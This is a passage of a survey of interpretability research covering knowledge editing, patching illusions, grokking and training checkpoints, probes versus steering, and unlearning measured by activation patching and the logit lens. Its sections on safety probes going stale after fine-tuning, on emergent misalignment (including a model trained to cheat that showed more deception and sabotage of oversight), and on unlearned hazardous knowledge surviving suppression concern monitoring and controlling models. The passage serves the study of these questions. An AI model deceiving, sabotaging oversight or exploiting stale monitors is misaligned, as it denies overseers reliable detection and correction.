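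ROME may have left little for tracing to predict, since its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, each with four editing methods. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noised prompt, a task that has little practical use and closely copies the tracing procedure.

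Tracing shows which activations carry enough information to restore the right answer, while an edit only has to produce a signal strong enough to outweigh the existing ones. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 4 points to the score for "Spain", and layer 6 adds nothing. An edit to layer 6 that leads to 9 extra points for "Sweden" will change the answer, although layer 6 never held the original fact and layers 16 to 20 still add their 4 points to "Spain". Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored information in roughly this way, but they did not test the mechanism.

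Their results show that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact is stored in the edited layer, and that someone who wants to change a fact should choose the layer by testing edits. Both conclusions come from short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters. The results do not show that causal tracing is wrong about where GPT-J stores a fact.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

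In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that edits can work in the wrong place because intervening on a single direction can open a route to the output that the model does not normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that copies its input through three hidden units:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The third unit carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always 0. Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The runs differ along this direction because of h₁, but the patch spreads the difference over both units, raising each by 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output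 becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the second run's output, even though the patch did not change the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a likely real case in GPT-2 small. In an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had not found important, they searched for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. Patching along the best direction cut the right name's lead by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. Patching the entire block raised the lead by 8%. The same correction had much less effect on a direction in the residual stream, where the cut went from 140.7% to 127.5%.

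Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that such directions reflect how the network represents information. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on stored facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so each direction probably would not work on other facts.

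Their main technical objection is that the correction also rejects the third hidden unit, h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They calculate that removing the part of h₃'s direction that cannot affect the output lowers the patch's result from 5 to 1.8. But they get 1.8 only because they don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as the standard patching formula requires. With rescaling, the result is 5 again. The misleading combination of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, so in this small network the correction does not distinguish it from h₃.

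The result from patching the entire MLP block does not depend on that correction, and it is the better reason to doubt that the block normally supplies the information. A researcher therefore needs to show that the component containing a direction matters on ordinary inputs before claiming that the model normally uses that direction.

Wu and colleagues also searched for the same information about name order in the attention heads of one layer, and measured how often swapping it made the model switch names. Swapping it in the layer's combined attention output worked about 48% of the time. Swapping it in any single head worked 0% of the time, and swapping it in the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time. Someone who tested the heads one by one would have concluded that none of them carried the information.

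## Judging a model from one training checkpoint

Nearly all the experiments on layers, heads and neurons used models that had finished training. Someone can inspect every part of a network at one checkpoint and still misjudge it, because the same inspection a few thousand training steps earlier or later would have led to a different conclusion.

The best-known example is grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2). Each network saw part of a table of sums or other operations and had to fill in the rest. In the most striking run, on division modulo 97, the network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed almost no ability to answer new ones until about step 100,000. It needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of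 those right. Anyone testing it at step 50,000 could reasonably have concluded that it had memorised its examples and would never learn the rule.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside a one-layer transformer as it learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. From the finished network, they worked out its algorithm. It turns the numbers a and b into angles, adds the angles, and scores each candidate answer c by roughly

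score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where the αₖ are weights and k takes five values, the "key frequencies" 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

The researchers then went back through training with two progress measures. Both use the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answers a low probability. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the output scores except the key frequencies and a constant, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies, so it rises when the network starts using the algorithm on examples it had previously memorised.

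| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new sums | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Memorisation |
| 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High | The algorithm forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | The network sheds its memorised answers |

A behaviour test at epoch 9,000 would therefore have missed an algorithm that was largely in place. An inspector would have struggled to find it then too, because both measures require the key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues add that the measures cannot be used to predict when the sudden improvement will come.

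### Readable at step 1,000, steerable almost never

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for a similar delay in language models and also tested steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the last step, 143,000. It uses four families of tasks: one contrasts answer formats, one adds distracting cues, one sets the right answer against the model's default expectation, and one adds related but wrong material.

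For each combination, Xun measured how well a linear probe on the residual stream could recover the correct label, expressed as an AUC. The model's own output got an AUC as well, based on the margin

s = score of the designated answer − highest score of any other token.

To test steering, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations where the probe had read them, and recorded the average change in s. Random directions of the same length gave a baseline:

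z = (change from the probe's direction − mean change from random directions) / standard deviation of the random changes.

Values of z between −2 and 2 counted as no effect.

The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onward. The outputs took far longer to carry the same information, as the AUCs for the four models with complete records show.

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 143,000 |
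|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.665 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.968 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.815 | 0.909 |

In the 2.8B and 12B models, the output reached 0.9 at least 63,000 steps after the probe did, and the output of the other two models never reached it.

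Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, including every model's final checkpoint. In four others, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, it pushed the output away from the answer. It helped once, in the 12B model at step 8,000, but the effect was gone by step 16,000. If z follows a normal distribution when steering does nothing, chance would put about two of the 48 results outside the band, so the one success may well be noise. The four harmful results are harder to attribute to chance because they all fall among the twelve earliest results.

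Xun concludes that a high probe score supports using the probe as a monitor but not using its direction for control. Xun fixed the analysis in advance, and the results did not settle the study's two main hypotheses, which were about how the onset of control shifts with model size and over training. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, found smaller effects in the same direction, which counted as only weak support under the study's own rules.

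Some of the evidence is also weaker than the headline claim suggests, because the measurements became noisier as the models grew. The largest steering effect in the study was 0.016 points, about half the noise level in the two biggest models, so an effect of similar size in those models would have gone unnoticed.

Xun also reports that the activations' typical size along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold during training, while a push of length 1 moved the margin by at most 0.11% of that size in the largest models. Because the push stayed at length 1 as the activations grew, this percentage would have shrunk even if the push's effect had stayed the same. The percentage therefore doesn't by itself support Xun's account that the network uses the information less and less while representing it more strongly.

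### Steering towards the right answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, also steered Pythia models, and in their experiment steering changed the models' answers. Their prompts paired six names with six tasks, added distracting text, and asked for the task that went with one name. When the model answered wrongly, the researchers added a vector pointing from its answer towards the one a probe had decoded. This vector was half as long as the activation itself, which is probably far larger than Xun's. For comparison, they also steered towards the correct answer and in a random direction.

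| Model and step | Errors | Repaired, right answer as target | Repaired, probe's answer as target | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia 1.4B, 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia 1.4B, 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

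By step 8,000, steering towards the right answer repaired 80% of the smaller model's errors, so the activations there could already control the output. Steering towards the probe's answer repaired 183 fewer. The two kinds of steering are identical when the probe picks the right answer, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61% of the model's errors. Better targets probably explain much of the later gain in this model, but in the 6.9B model both kinds of steering improved a lot, and Ravulapalli and Chadha could not separate the causes.

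At step 8,000, steering with the probe also turned enough correct answers into wrong ones to lower the smaller model's overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the end of training, the same procedure raised it from 32.3% to 75.3%.

The timing also differed from Xun's result. Probe accuracy rose gradually in the models with at least a billion parameters and stayed near chance in the two smallest. A test specified in advance found no clear difference between when the probe began to succeed and when the model did. However, the probe already beat chance at the first checkpoint, so its starting point is unknown. How early information becomes readable and whether steering works seem to depend heavily on the task and the strength of the steering.

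In both studies, the researchers also had to work around a widely copied release of Pythia 2.8B that contains identical weights under different checkpoint labels. Xun detected the error by comparing digital fingerprints of the files and switched to a correct copy, while Ravulapalli and Chadha left the model out. A researcher who didn't check for this could measure the same network several times and conclude that training had changed nothing.

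### Signals that come before the skill

Other work also finds answers in the activations before the model can give them. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, for instance, reports this for all eight tasks it examined. Some signals of this kind need no learning, so finding one doesn't show that the model has begun to acquire the skill.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector to the activations of one of nine sentences in a prompt and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The early probe score is weak evidence that the model would later gain this ability,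 because a large disturbance leaves traces in the later layers of almost any network. A probe on the untrained network, whose weights were still random, already scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

For this reason, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) includes a probe of the untrained network among its controls. Xun's earliest checkpoint was step 1,000, so that study cannot show how much of its near-perfect readability came from training.

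Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, studied a 30-million-parameter recurrent model that runs the same four layers several times before answering. The questions required it to chain together relations in an invented world. At one training checkpoint, a measure of how the model responded to a question's content reached 93.25. A control for how it parsed the question reached 88.5, and Lam-Muir had decided in advance that anything up to 89.5 might be an artefact. At the same checkpoint, accuracy on new two-step questions was 0.025, the same as guessing among the 40 possible answers.

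Lam-Muir concludes only that the signal exceeded both its control and the preset limit by a modest margin while accuracy was near the floor. The result does not show when any mechanism formed or that the model used the signal.

Probe accuracy could not be validly compared across checkpoints here, so plotting it could not answer the question of timing. The probe was supposed to find answers that the model could not yet give, so only questions the model still got wrong were eligible. As the model learned, questions left the pool, and a change in accuracy could reflect the remaining questions instead of the network. No pool with at least two questions for each of the 40 answers stayed eligible across even two neighbouring checkpoints. Comparisons of probe accuracy on a model's errors at different stages, including those by Ravulapalli and Chadha, face a similar difficulty because the errors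 are not the same ones.

The model's behaviour gave little warning either. When Lam-Muir phrased the questions as English-like sentences, the model took 13,055 epochs to master three-step questions. During that time it never got more than 3 of 40 new four-step questions right, and it got none right at the end. Once four-step questions were added to its training data, it answered more than 95% of new ones correctly within eight epochs. The score of zero was accurate for that checkpoint, but it was a very poor guide to how much more training the skill would take.

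### Better answers with an unchanged probe score

Conversely, behaviour can change while a probe's readings stay flat. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tracked a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model's first-try accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, the share it solved at least once rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of about three problems.

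Bangera and Gupta planted a mistake in an early step of a correct solution, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers. They trained probes to detect the mistake from the activations at a later step that depended on the altered one. Across three kinds of mistake, the AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. Someone who tracked only this measure would have concluded that training had no effect.

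A flat result can also mean that the method is insensitive, so the researchers ran a positive control, a test in which a working method should find something. They used the same procedure to tell early checkpoints from late ones, based on activations from unaltered solutions. The probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.93 at the final answer token, so the method can evidently detect an effect of training. At the intermediate reasoning steps, the probe was close to chance.

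Bangera and Gupta conclude that the training changed which answers the model gives without changing how it represents mistakes. The control makes this more convincing, but only for planted arithmetic errors in one small model whose accuracy changed by three points. The model may have changed in ways that a linear probe misses. Bangera and Gupta also suggest that an error probe trained on the original model should keep working throughout training. Their flat curve does not test this, because they fitted a new probe at each checkpoint.

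### Why a probe goes out of date

A probe fitted at one checkpoint depends on where the network stores the information at that checkpoint. Suppose a probe flags a prompt as harmful when the first number in the prompt's activation exceeds 1. Harmful prompts give (2, 0) and harmless ones give (0, 0), so the probe catches every harmful prompt. Further training moves the signal to the second number, so harmful prompts now give (0, 2). The old probe flags none of them, although a newly fitted one would still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

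Ravulapalli and Chadha measured a milder version of this in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model during reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 86.4% to 71.4% on later checkpoints, but fell only to 79.2% when probes were refitted at each checkpoint. Refitting recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The rest was probably lost because the information had become harder to read with any linear probe.

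This is a practical problem for developers who use probes to monitor a deployed model and then update it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested safety probes from several open models after routine updates. The probes mostly still worked when the weights were stored less precisely, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) often made them unreliable. Realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired every probe that needed it, without any labelled examples. The paper recommends rechecking monitors by default after fine-tuning. Without a recheck, an outdated monitor could keep giving low scores while missing what it was built to detect.

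### A feature that rose while the behaviour tests still read zero

Inspecting a model during training could also warn auditors before its behaviour changes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found some evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

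The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to a middle layer of GPT-4o. This tool describes each activation as a combination of a few features, drawn here from a set of 2.1 million, each with its own direction. For every feature, they calculated

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before it,

using 44 test questions. They then steered with the 1,000 most promising features. The one with the strongest control over misalignment responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

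In the early-warning test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the model on different mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score was above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

OpenAI has presented the work as a possible path to an early warning system during training. However, the mixture experiment compared models after fine-tuning and did not track one as it became misaligned. The feature responded at a smaller share of bad data, which does not show that it would respond at an earlier step in a training run. It is also unclear whether the model trained on 5% bad data was misaligned at all. The feature may have revealed a tendency that 44 questions did not detect, or a change too slight to matter.

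A model trained to cheat on coding problems gives stronger support for treating higher activity in the toxic persona feature as a warning. It also scored 0% on the standard questions, and the feature was more active than normal, but other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

The method needs at least two checkpoints because it looks for a change from the original model. Wang and colleagues also knew which behaviour they were looking for, and the fine-tuning was brief enough for the same set of features to fit both versions. They expect the method to be harder to apply when the problem is unknown or the training is longer.

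The search for features that became more active also missed an important one that became less active. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the feature whose activity dropped most in misaligned models. This feature seems to represent the helpful assistant, and restoring it reduced the misalignment score to below 1%, a larger reduction than steering with any other feature produced.

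A safety assessment can also become outdated quickly. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, only one ambiguous case of misalignment remained. An auditor would have reached opposite conclusions immediately before and after this training.

### Abilities that fade during training

The last checkpoint, usually the one people use, doesn't show everything the model could do earlier in training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a small network first labelled items by looking up matching examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. With more training, it relied on item-label pairings stored in its weights and lost its ability to learn from the prompt. For part of the run, it used both strategies.

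The direction of this shift can vary by task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found the same shift when a network learned to recognise written characters, but the reverse when it learned to predict points on a curve, where it relied on its weights first and the prompt later. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes rules that language models learn and then lose during ordinary pretraining, and links their survival to how often the training data supports them.

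There are signs that large models also lose some abilities during training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model, solved some problems midway through training that it could no longer solve by the end, even though its overall score kept rising. The paper calls this finding preliminary. With many problems and many checkpoints, some problems will look easier midway through training by chance.

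An ability that the model lost during training may not matter to someone deciding whether to use the released version. But if a developer argues that the training data never taught the model a skill, a test of the final checkpoint is weak evidence, because the model may have learned the skill and then lost it.

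## Knowledge that looked erased after unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as a private address, the text of a novel, or facts that would help someone make a weapon. The surest way would be to train the model again from scratch without the texts that contain this knowledge, but that is too expensive to do for every request. Developers usually train the existing model a little further instead. They may penalise it for giving the right answer, reward it for writing "I don't know", or push its activations on the topic away from their usual values. The result should behave like a model that never saw the texts, while keeping everything else it has learned.

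A model that no longer answers questions about a topic after unlearning may still contain the knowledge, because the extra training rewarded it for not answering, which it can do without losing anything. Its replies may be identical to those of a model that has lost the knowledge, so questioning it may not reveal the difference. Whether the knowledge remains matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then alter the activations or train the model further.

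### Leftovers in early unlearned models

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a version of Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Its familiarity with the books, measured by how well it continued passages about Harry Potter, fell by 77%. Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested the same model in other ways in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). It answered trivia questions about as well as the original model, and slightly better when the answers were short. Linear probes on its activations picked the right answer to easy two-choice questions as accurately as probes on the original model.

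Lynch and colleagues also trained the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, and its familiarity with them rose close to the original model's. This is weaker evidence than the trivia result, because any model would learn something from 8,000 sentences. A fair comparison would need a model that had never been trained on the books.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used editing methods such as ROME to delete single facts, then applied the logit lens to the middle layers and collected 20 candidate answers. The deleted answer was among them 38% of the time. Rephrasing the question and sampling 20 answers recovered it 29% of the time.

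The researchers then changed the edit so that it also removed the answer from the middle-layer readings, which cut the lens's success from 38% to 2.4%. The new edit gave less protection against attacks it was not designed for, including rephrased questions. A developer can therefore train a model to give low lens readings, which makes those readings much weaker evidence of whether the fact is gone.

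*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Hong and colleagues restored parts of unlearned models to their earlier state. They found that the unlearning training had mostly changed how strongly the last MLP blocks drew on stored information, and that the stored vectors were unaltered.

### Patching the unlearned model into the original

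These studies showed that knowledge could remain after unlearning, but they did not provide a common scale for how much. Lee and colleagues propose one, the Unlearning Depth Score. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom no model can have met in its earlier training. The score needs three models:

- The full model has learned about all the authors.
- The retain model has learned about all of them except the 20 to be forgotten, so it shows what real ignorance looks like.
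- The unlearned model started as the full model and then went through unlearning for those 20 authors.

The researchers give the full model a question and the opening words of the answer, such as "Ji-Yeon Park was born in", and record the log-probability it assigns to the rest, "Seoul, South Korea". They then replace the full model's activations at one layer with those of another model reading the same text, but only at the positions from which the full model predicts the rest of the answer. If the full model's remaining layers can still produce "Seoul", the inserted activations must have contained usable information about it.

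In the first stage, the activations come from the retain model:

d₁(n) = log-probability in the full model − log-probability after patching in layer n of the retain model.

A large d₁ means that layer n of the full model contains information about the answer that the retain model lacks. Layers where d₁ is 0.05 or less are excluded. These tend to be early layers, probably because the full model can still retrieve the fact in later layers from the unpatched words of the question.

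The second stage repeats the measurement with activations from the unlearned model, which gives d₂(n). Then

layer erasure ratio(n) = d₂(n) / d₁(n),

with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If the unlearned model's activations do as much damage as the retain model's, the ratio is 1 and the knowledge is gone from that layer. If they do no damage, it is 0. The score for one question is a weighted average in which layers that held more of the knowledge count for more:

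score = Σ d₁(n) × ratio(n) / Σ d₁(n).

As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models whose training they had controlled. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on all 20 authors scored 0.002, and one trained on only half of them scored 0.496. For 8-billion-parameter Llamas, the scores were 0.000 and 0.455. The score therefore tracks how much of the material a model was trained on, at least when the difference comes from ordinary training.

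### The "historical fiction" example

One of the facts the unlearned model was trained to forget was that an author writes historical fiction. The training rewarded "I don't know" over the real answer. Lee and colleagues scored this fact with both patching and the logit lens. For the lens score, they read each model's middle layers through the full model's output step, then computed the ratios and the average as they did for patching.

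| Layer | Patching: d₁ | Patching: d₂ | Patching: ratio | Lens: retain model's shortfall | Lens: unlearned model's shortfall | Lens: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.00 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.00 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

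The lens score was 0.801, which suggests that the fact was mostly erased. The patching score was 0.209, which suggests that it was mostly intact. The five layers shown give a patching score of

(0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436) / (0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713) = 0.862 / 4.249 ≈ 0.203.

The published 0.209 is slightly different because it uses all the layers that passed the threshold.

At layer 13, patching the retain model's activations into the full model cut the probability of each answer token to about 27% of its original value on average, while patching in the unlearned model's activations cut it only to about 74%. The full model's last two layers could evidently still use the unlearned model's activations. The lens skips those layers and, as in the earlier toy example, gives wrong readings for activations whose coordinates have shifted.

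Through the lens, the answer was much harder to read at layer 13 in the unlearned model (a shortfall of 2.465) than in the retain model (0.926), which had never learned it. Ignorance alone would give a shortfall of about 0.926, so the excess suggests that unlearning had disturbed the activations or pushed the answer down. The ratio doesn't show this excess because it is capped at 1, the value for complete erasure.

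At the last layer, the two methods agree because only the output step remains, and both apply it. The lens correctly shows the fact largely intact there, but someone who used it only on the middle layers would have wrongly concluded that the fact had been erased. The fact wasn't well hidden, since the final activations still yielded about 65% of the full model's probability for each token when given the opening words of the answer.

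### Twenty measures compared

A single example can't show how often the lens fails. Lee and colleagues therefore compared 20 measures of erasure, including their own, in two tests on 1-billion-parameter models.

The first test, of faithfulness, used 60 models, half of which had learned about the 20 authors and half of which had not. The researchers used AUC to score how well each measure separated the two groups. The second test, of robustness, used 150 unlearned models produced by eight methods. For each measure, the researchers kept the models that counted as successfully unlearned by that measure and still performed well in general. They then stored the weights at lower precision, or trained the models for one pass on the forgotten material, and checked whether the measure stayed stable.

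After retraining, a stable measure should change about as much for the unlearned model as for the retain model, which is learning the material for the first time. If Δ is the change in the measure, then

relearning stability = 1 − |Δ(unlearned) − Δ(retain)| / (|Δ(unlearned)| + |Δ(retain)|).

Suppose a measure of correct answers rises by 0.1 in the retain model and by 0.6 in the unlearned one. The stability is 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 0.29. The unlearned model recovered far faster than the retain model learned, so the measure had probably missed knowledge that was still there.

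| Measure | Faithfulness | Stability, less precise weights | Stability, relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching (Unlearning Depth Score) | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The logit lens came second of the 20, so the "historical fiction" failure is not typical of it. But it scored only slightly higher than the best measure based on outputs alone, Extraction Strength, which measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word and scored 0.875 overall. Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers, was the best output measure at telling taught from untaught models, but it did badly once the unlearned models had a chance to relearn.

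CKA (centred kernel alignment) did worst. It compares two models' activations on the same inputs, and it is high when inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. An unlearned model then counts as erased to the extent that it has moved closer to the retain model:

erasure = (CKA(unlearned, retain) − CKA(full, retain)) / (1 − CKA(full, retain)).

Suppose the full model's similarity to the retain model is 0.95 and the unlearned model's is 0.97. The erasure score is (0.97 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95), or 0.4, but the activations may have changed for reasons unrelated to the 20 authors, since unlearning can rearrange activations without removing the facts. Brief retraining also rearranges them, which is why CKA's relearning stability is almost zero. That is the main reason its overall score is only 0.051, because the harmonic means used to combine the results are pulled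 down sharply by a single low value. CKA did separate taught from untaught models somewhat better than chance.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The 60 models in the faithfulness test had either learned the facts or never been trained on them, and none had been through unlearning. A high AUC there doesn't show that a measure is right about unlearned models, and nobody has an independent way to check what those models still know. Lee and colleagues, who invented the winning measure, also wrote the stability formulas, so they partly designed the comparison. They adapted earlier formulas that penalised only the return of knowledge. The change seems reasonable, since the older formulas gave a better score to a measure that fell when a model merely wrote worse.

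### Erasure that depends on the question

The amount of knowledge left also varied with the type of question. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the average patching score was 0.624 for the 21 yes/no questions, but below 0.05 for each of the other types: names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. An auditor who used only yes/no questions would have concluded that most of the knowledge had been erased, although the average over all 361 questions was 0.076. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of denial when the right answer is "yes", and so changes deeper layers, but they did not test this.

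A patching score of 0.77 best separated the taught models from the untaught ones. At the settings that did best on the usual benchmarks, only two of the eight unlearning methods passed this threshold. One of them, UNDIAL, had the highest patching score, 0.871, but did badly in tests of whether an outsider can tell that the forgotten texts were in the training data, so a good patching score does not guarantee privacy.

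All of this evidence comes from one benchmark of short, invented facts, and most of it from a 1-billion-parameter model. The score also requires a retain model, which takes little compute to make when the facts are invented and taught in a short round of training. If the knowledge came from the original training data, someone would have to train a whole new model without it. The second stage can run alone, and it ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it then gives no fixed threshold for counting a model as clean.

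### Low lens readings offered as proof

Other researchers have used low logit lens readings to argue that their methods really remove knowledge. Many of them test this on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites earlier researchers who ran an evaluation on WMDP and concluded that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it.

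*FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to do better. In Yi-6B-Chat, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.4% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered the score on the general test MMLU by only 1.5 points. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, the results stayed near those of the unlearned model and far below the original's. An automated search for prompts that would bring the answers back never raised biology accuracy above 28.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the method fundamentally alters the model's internal representations and makes removal more permanent.

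The results show that the original representations changed and that one strong kind of prompt attack did not reverse the change, but they are weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. FALCON's training pushes the model's activations on the forgotten topics away from their original directions and towards a partly random one. The lens reads activations in the original coordinates, so its readings would probably fall even if later layers could still use the content or a little retraining could recover it.

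In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) make a similar claim about unlearning that changes a single layer. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions about school chemistry, history and law in seven languages, with chemistry standing in for dangerous knowledge. They then used examples in English, Spanish and Portuguese to apply RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on the target topic towards a random vector.

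The behavioural results strongly favour changing a middle layer. Changing layer 30 left accuracy on chemistry in English at 86%. Changing layer 2 cut it to 2%, but also cut accuracy on history and law in German from 58% to 1%. Changing layer 9 cut chemistry accuracy to 2% or less in all seven languages, including the four not used for unlearning, and left accuracy on history and law in German at 49%.

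Li and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone by using the logit lens to read the probability of the right answer. When they changed layer 9, this probability fell from 29.39% to 1.50% for the English chemistry questions but barely moved for history and law (32.30% to 32.16%). They take this as confirmation that the method removes knowledge instead of suppressing the output.

The paper's own figures give a reason for doubt. Before the model had any of the extra chemistry training, the lens gave the right answer a probability of 23.04%, about what random guessing among four options would give. A model that had simply lost the extra training should return to roughly that level, but this one fell far below it, as in the "historical fiction" example. The most likely reason is that unlearning disrupted how the model handles these questions altogether, so that it no longer gives much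 probability to any of the options. The knowledge may be gone as well, but we can't tell that from the lens reading.

Some independent evidence supports RMU. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found nothing meaningful with layer-by-layer probes after RMU, though for another method the result depended on how they phrased the question.

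### Tests that could decide between removal and suppression

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, went further and tried to undo the unlearning. They first taught Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B about TOFU's fictional authors, then trained them to answer "I don't know" about 1% of those authors. The unlearning hardly changed activations in the early and middle layers, and most of the difference appeared in the late layers. Activations also did not return to their state before the models learned about the authors.

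Xiang and colleagues then had a copy of the model unlearn a different group of authors and recorded how its activations shifted. Subtracting this shift from the first unlearned model's activations recovered about half of the lost answers in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random shifts of the same size recovered much less. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten questions themselves. But the answers must still have been in the model, since the shift came from other authors and could not have supplied the forgotten facts.

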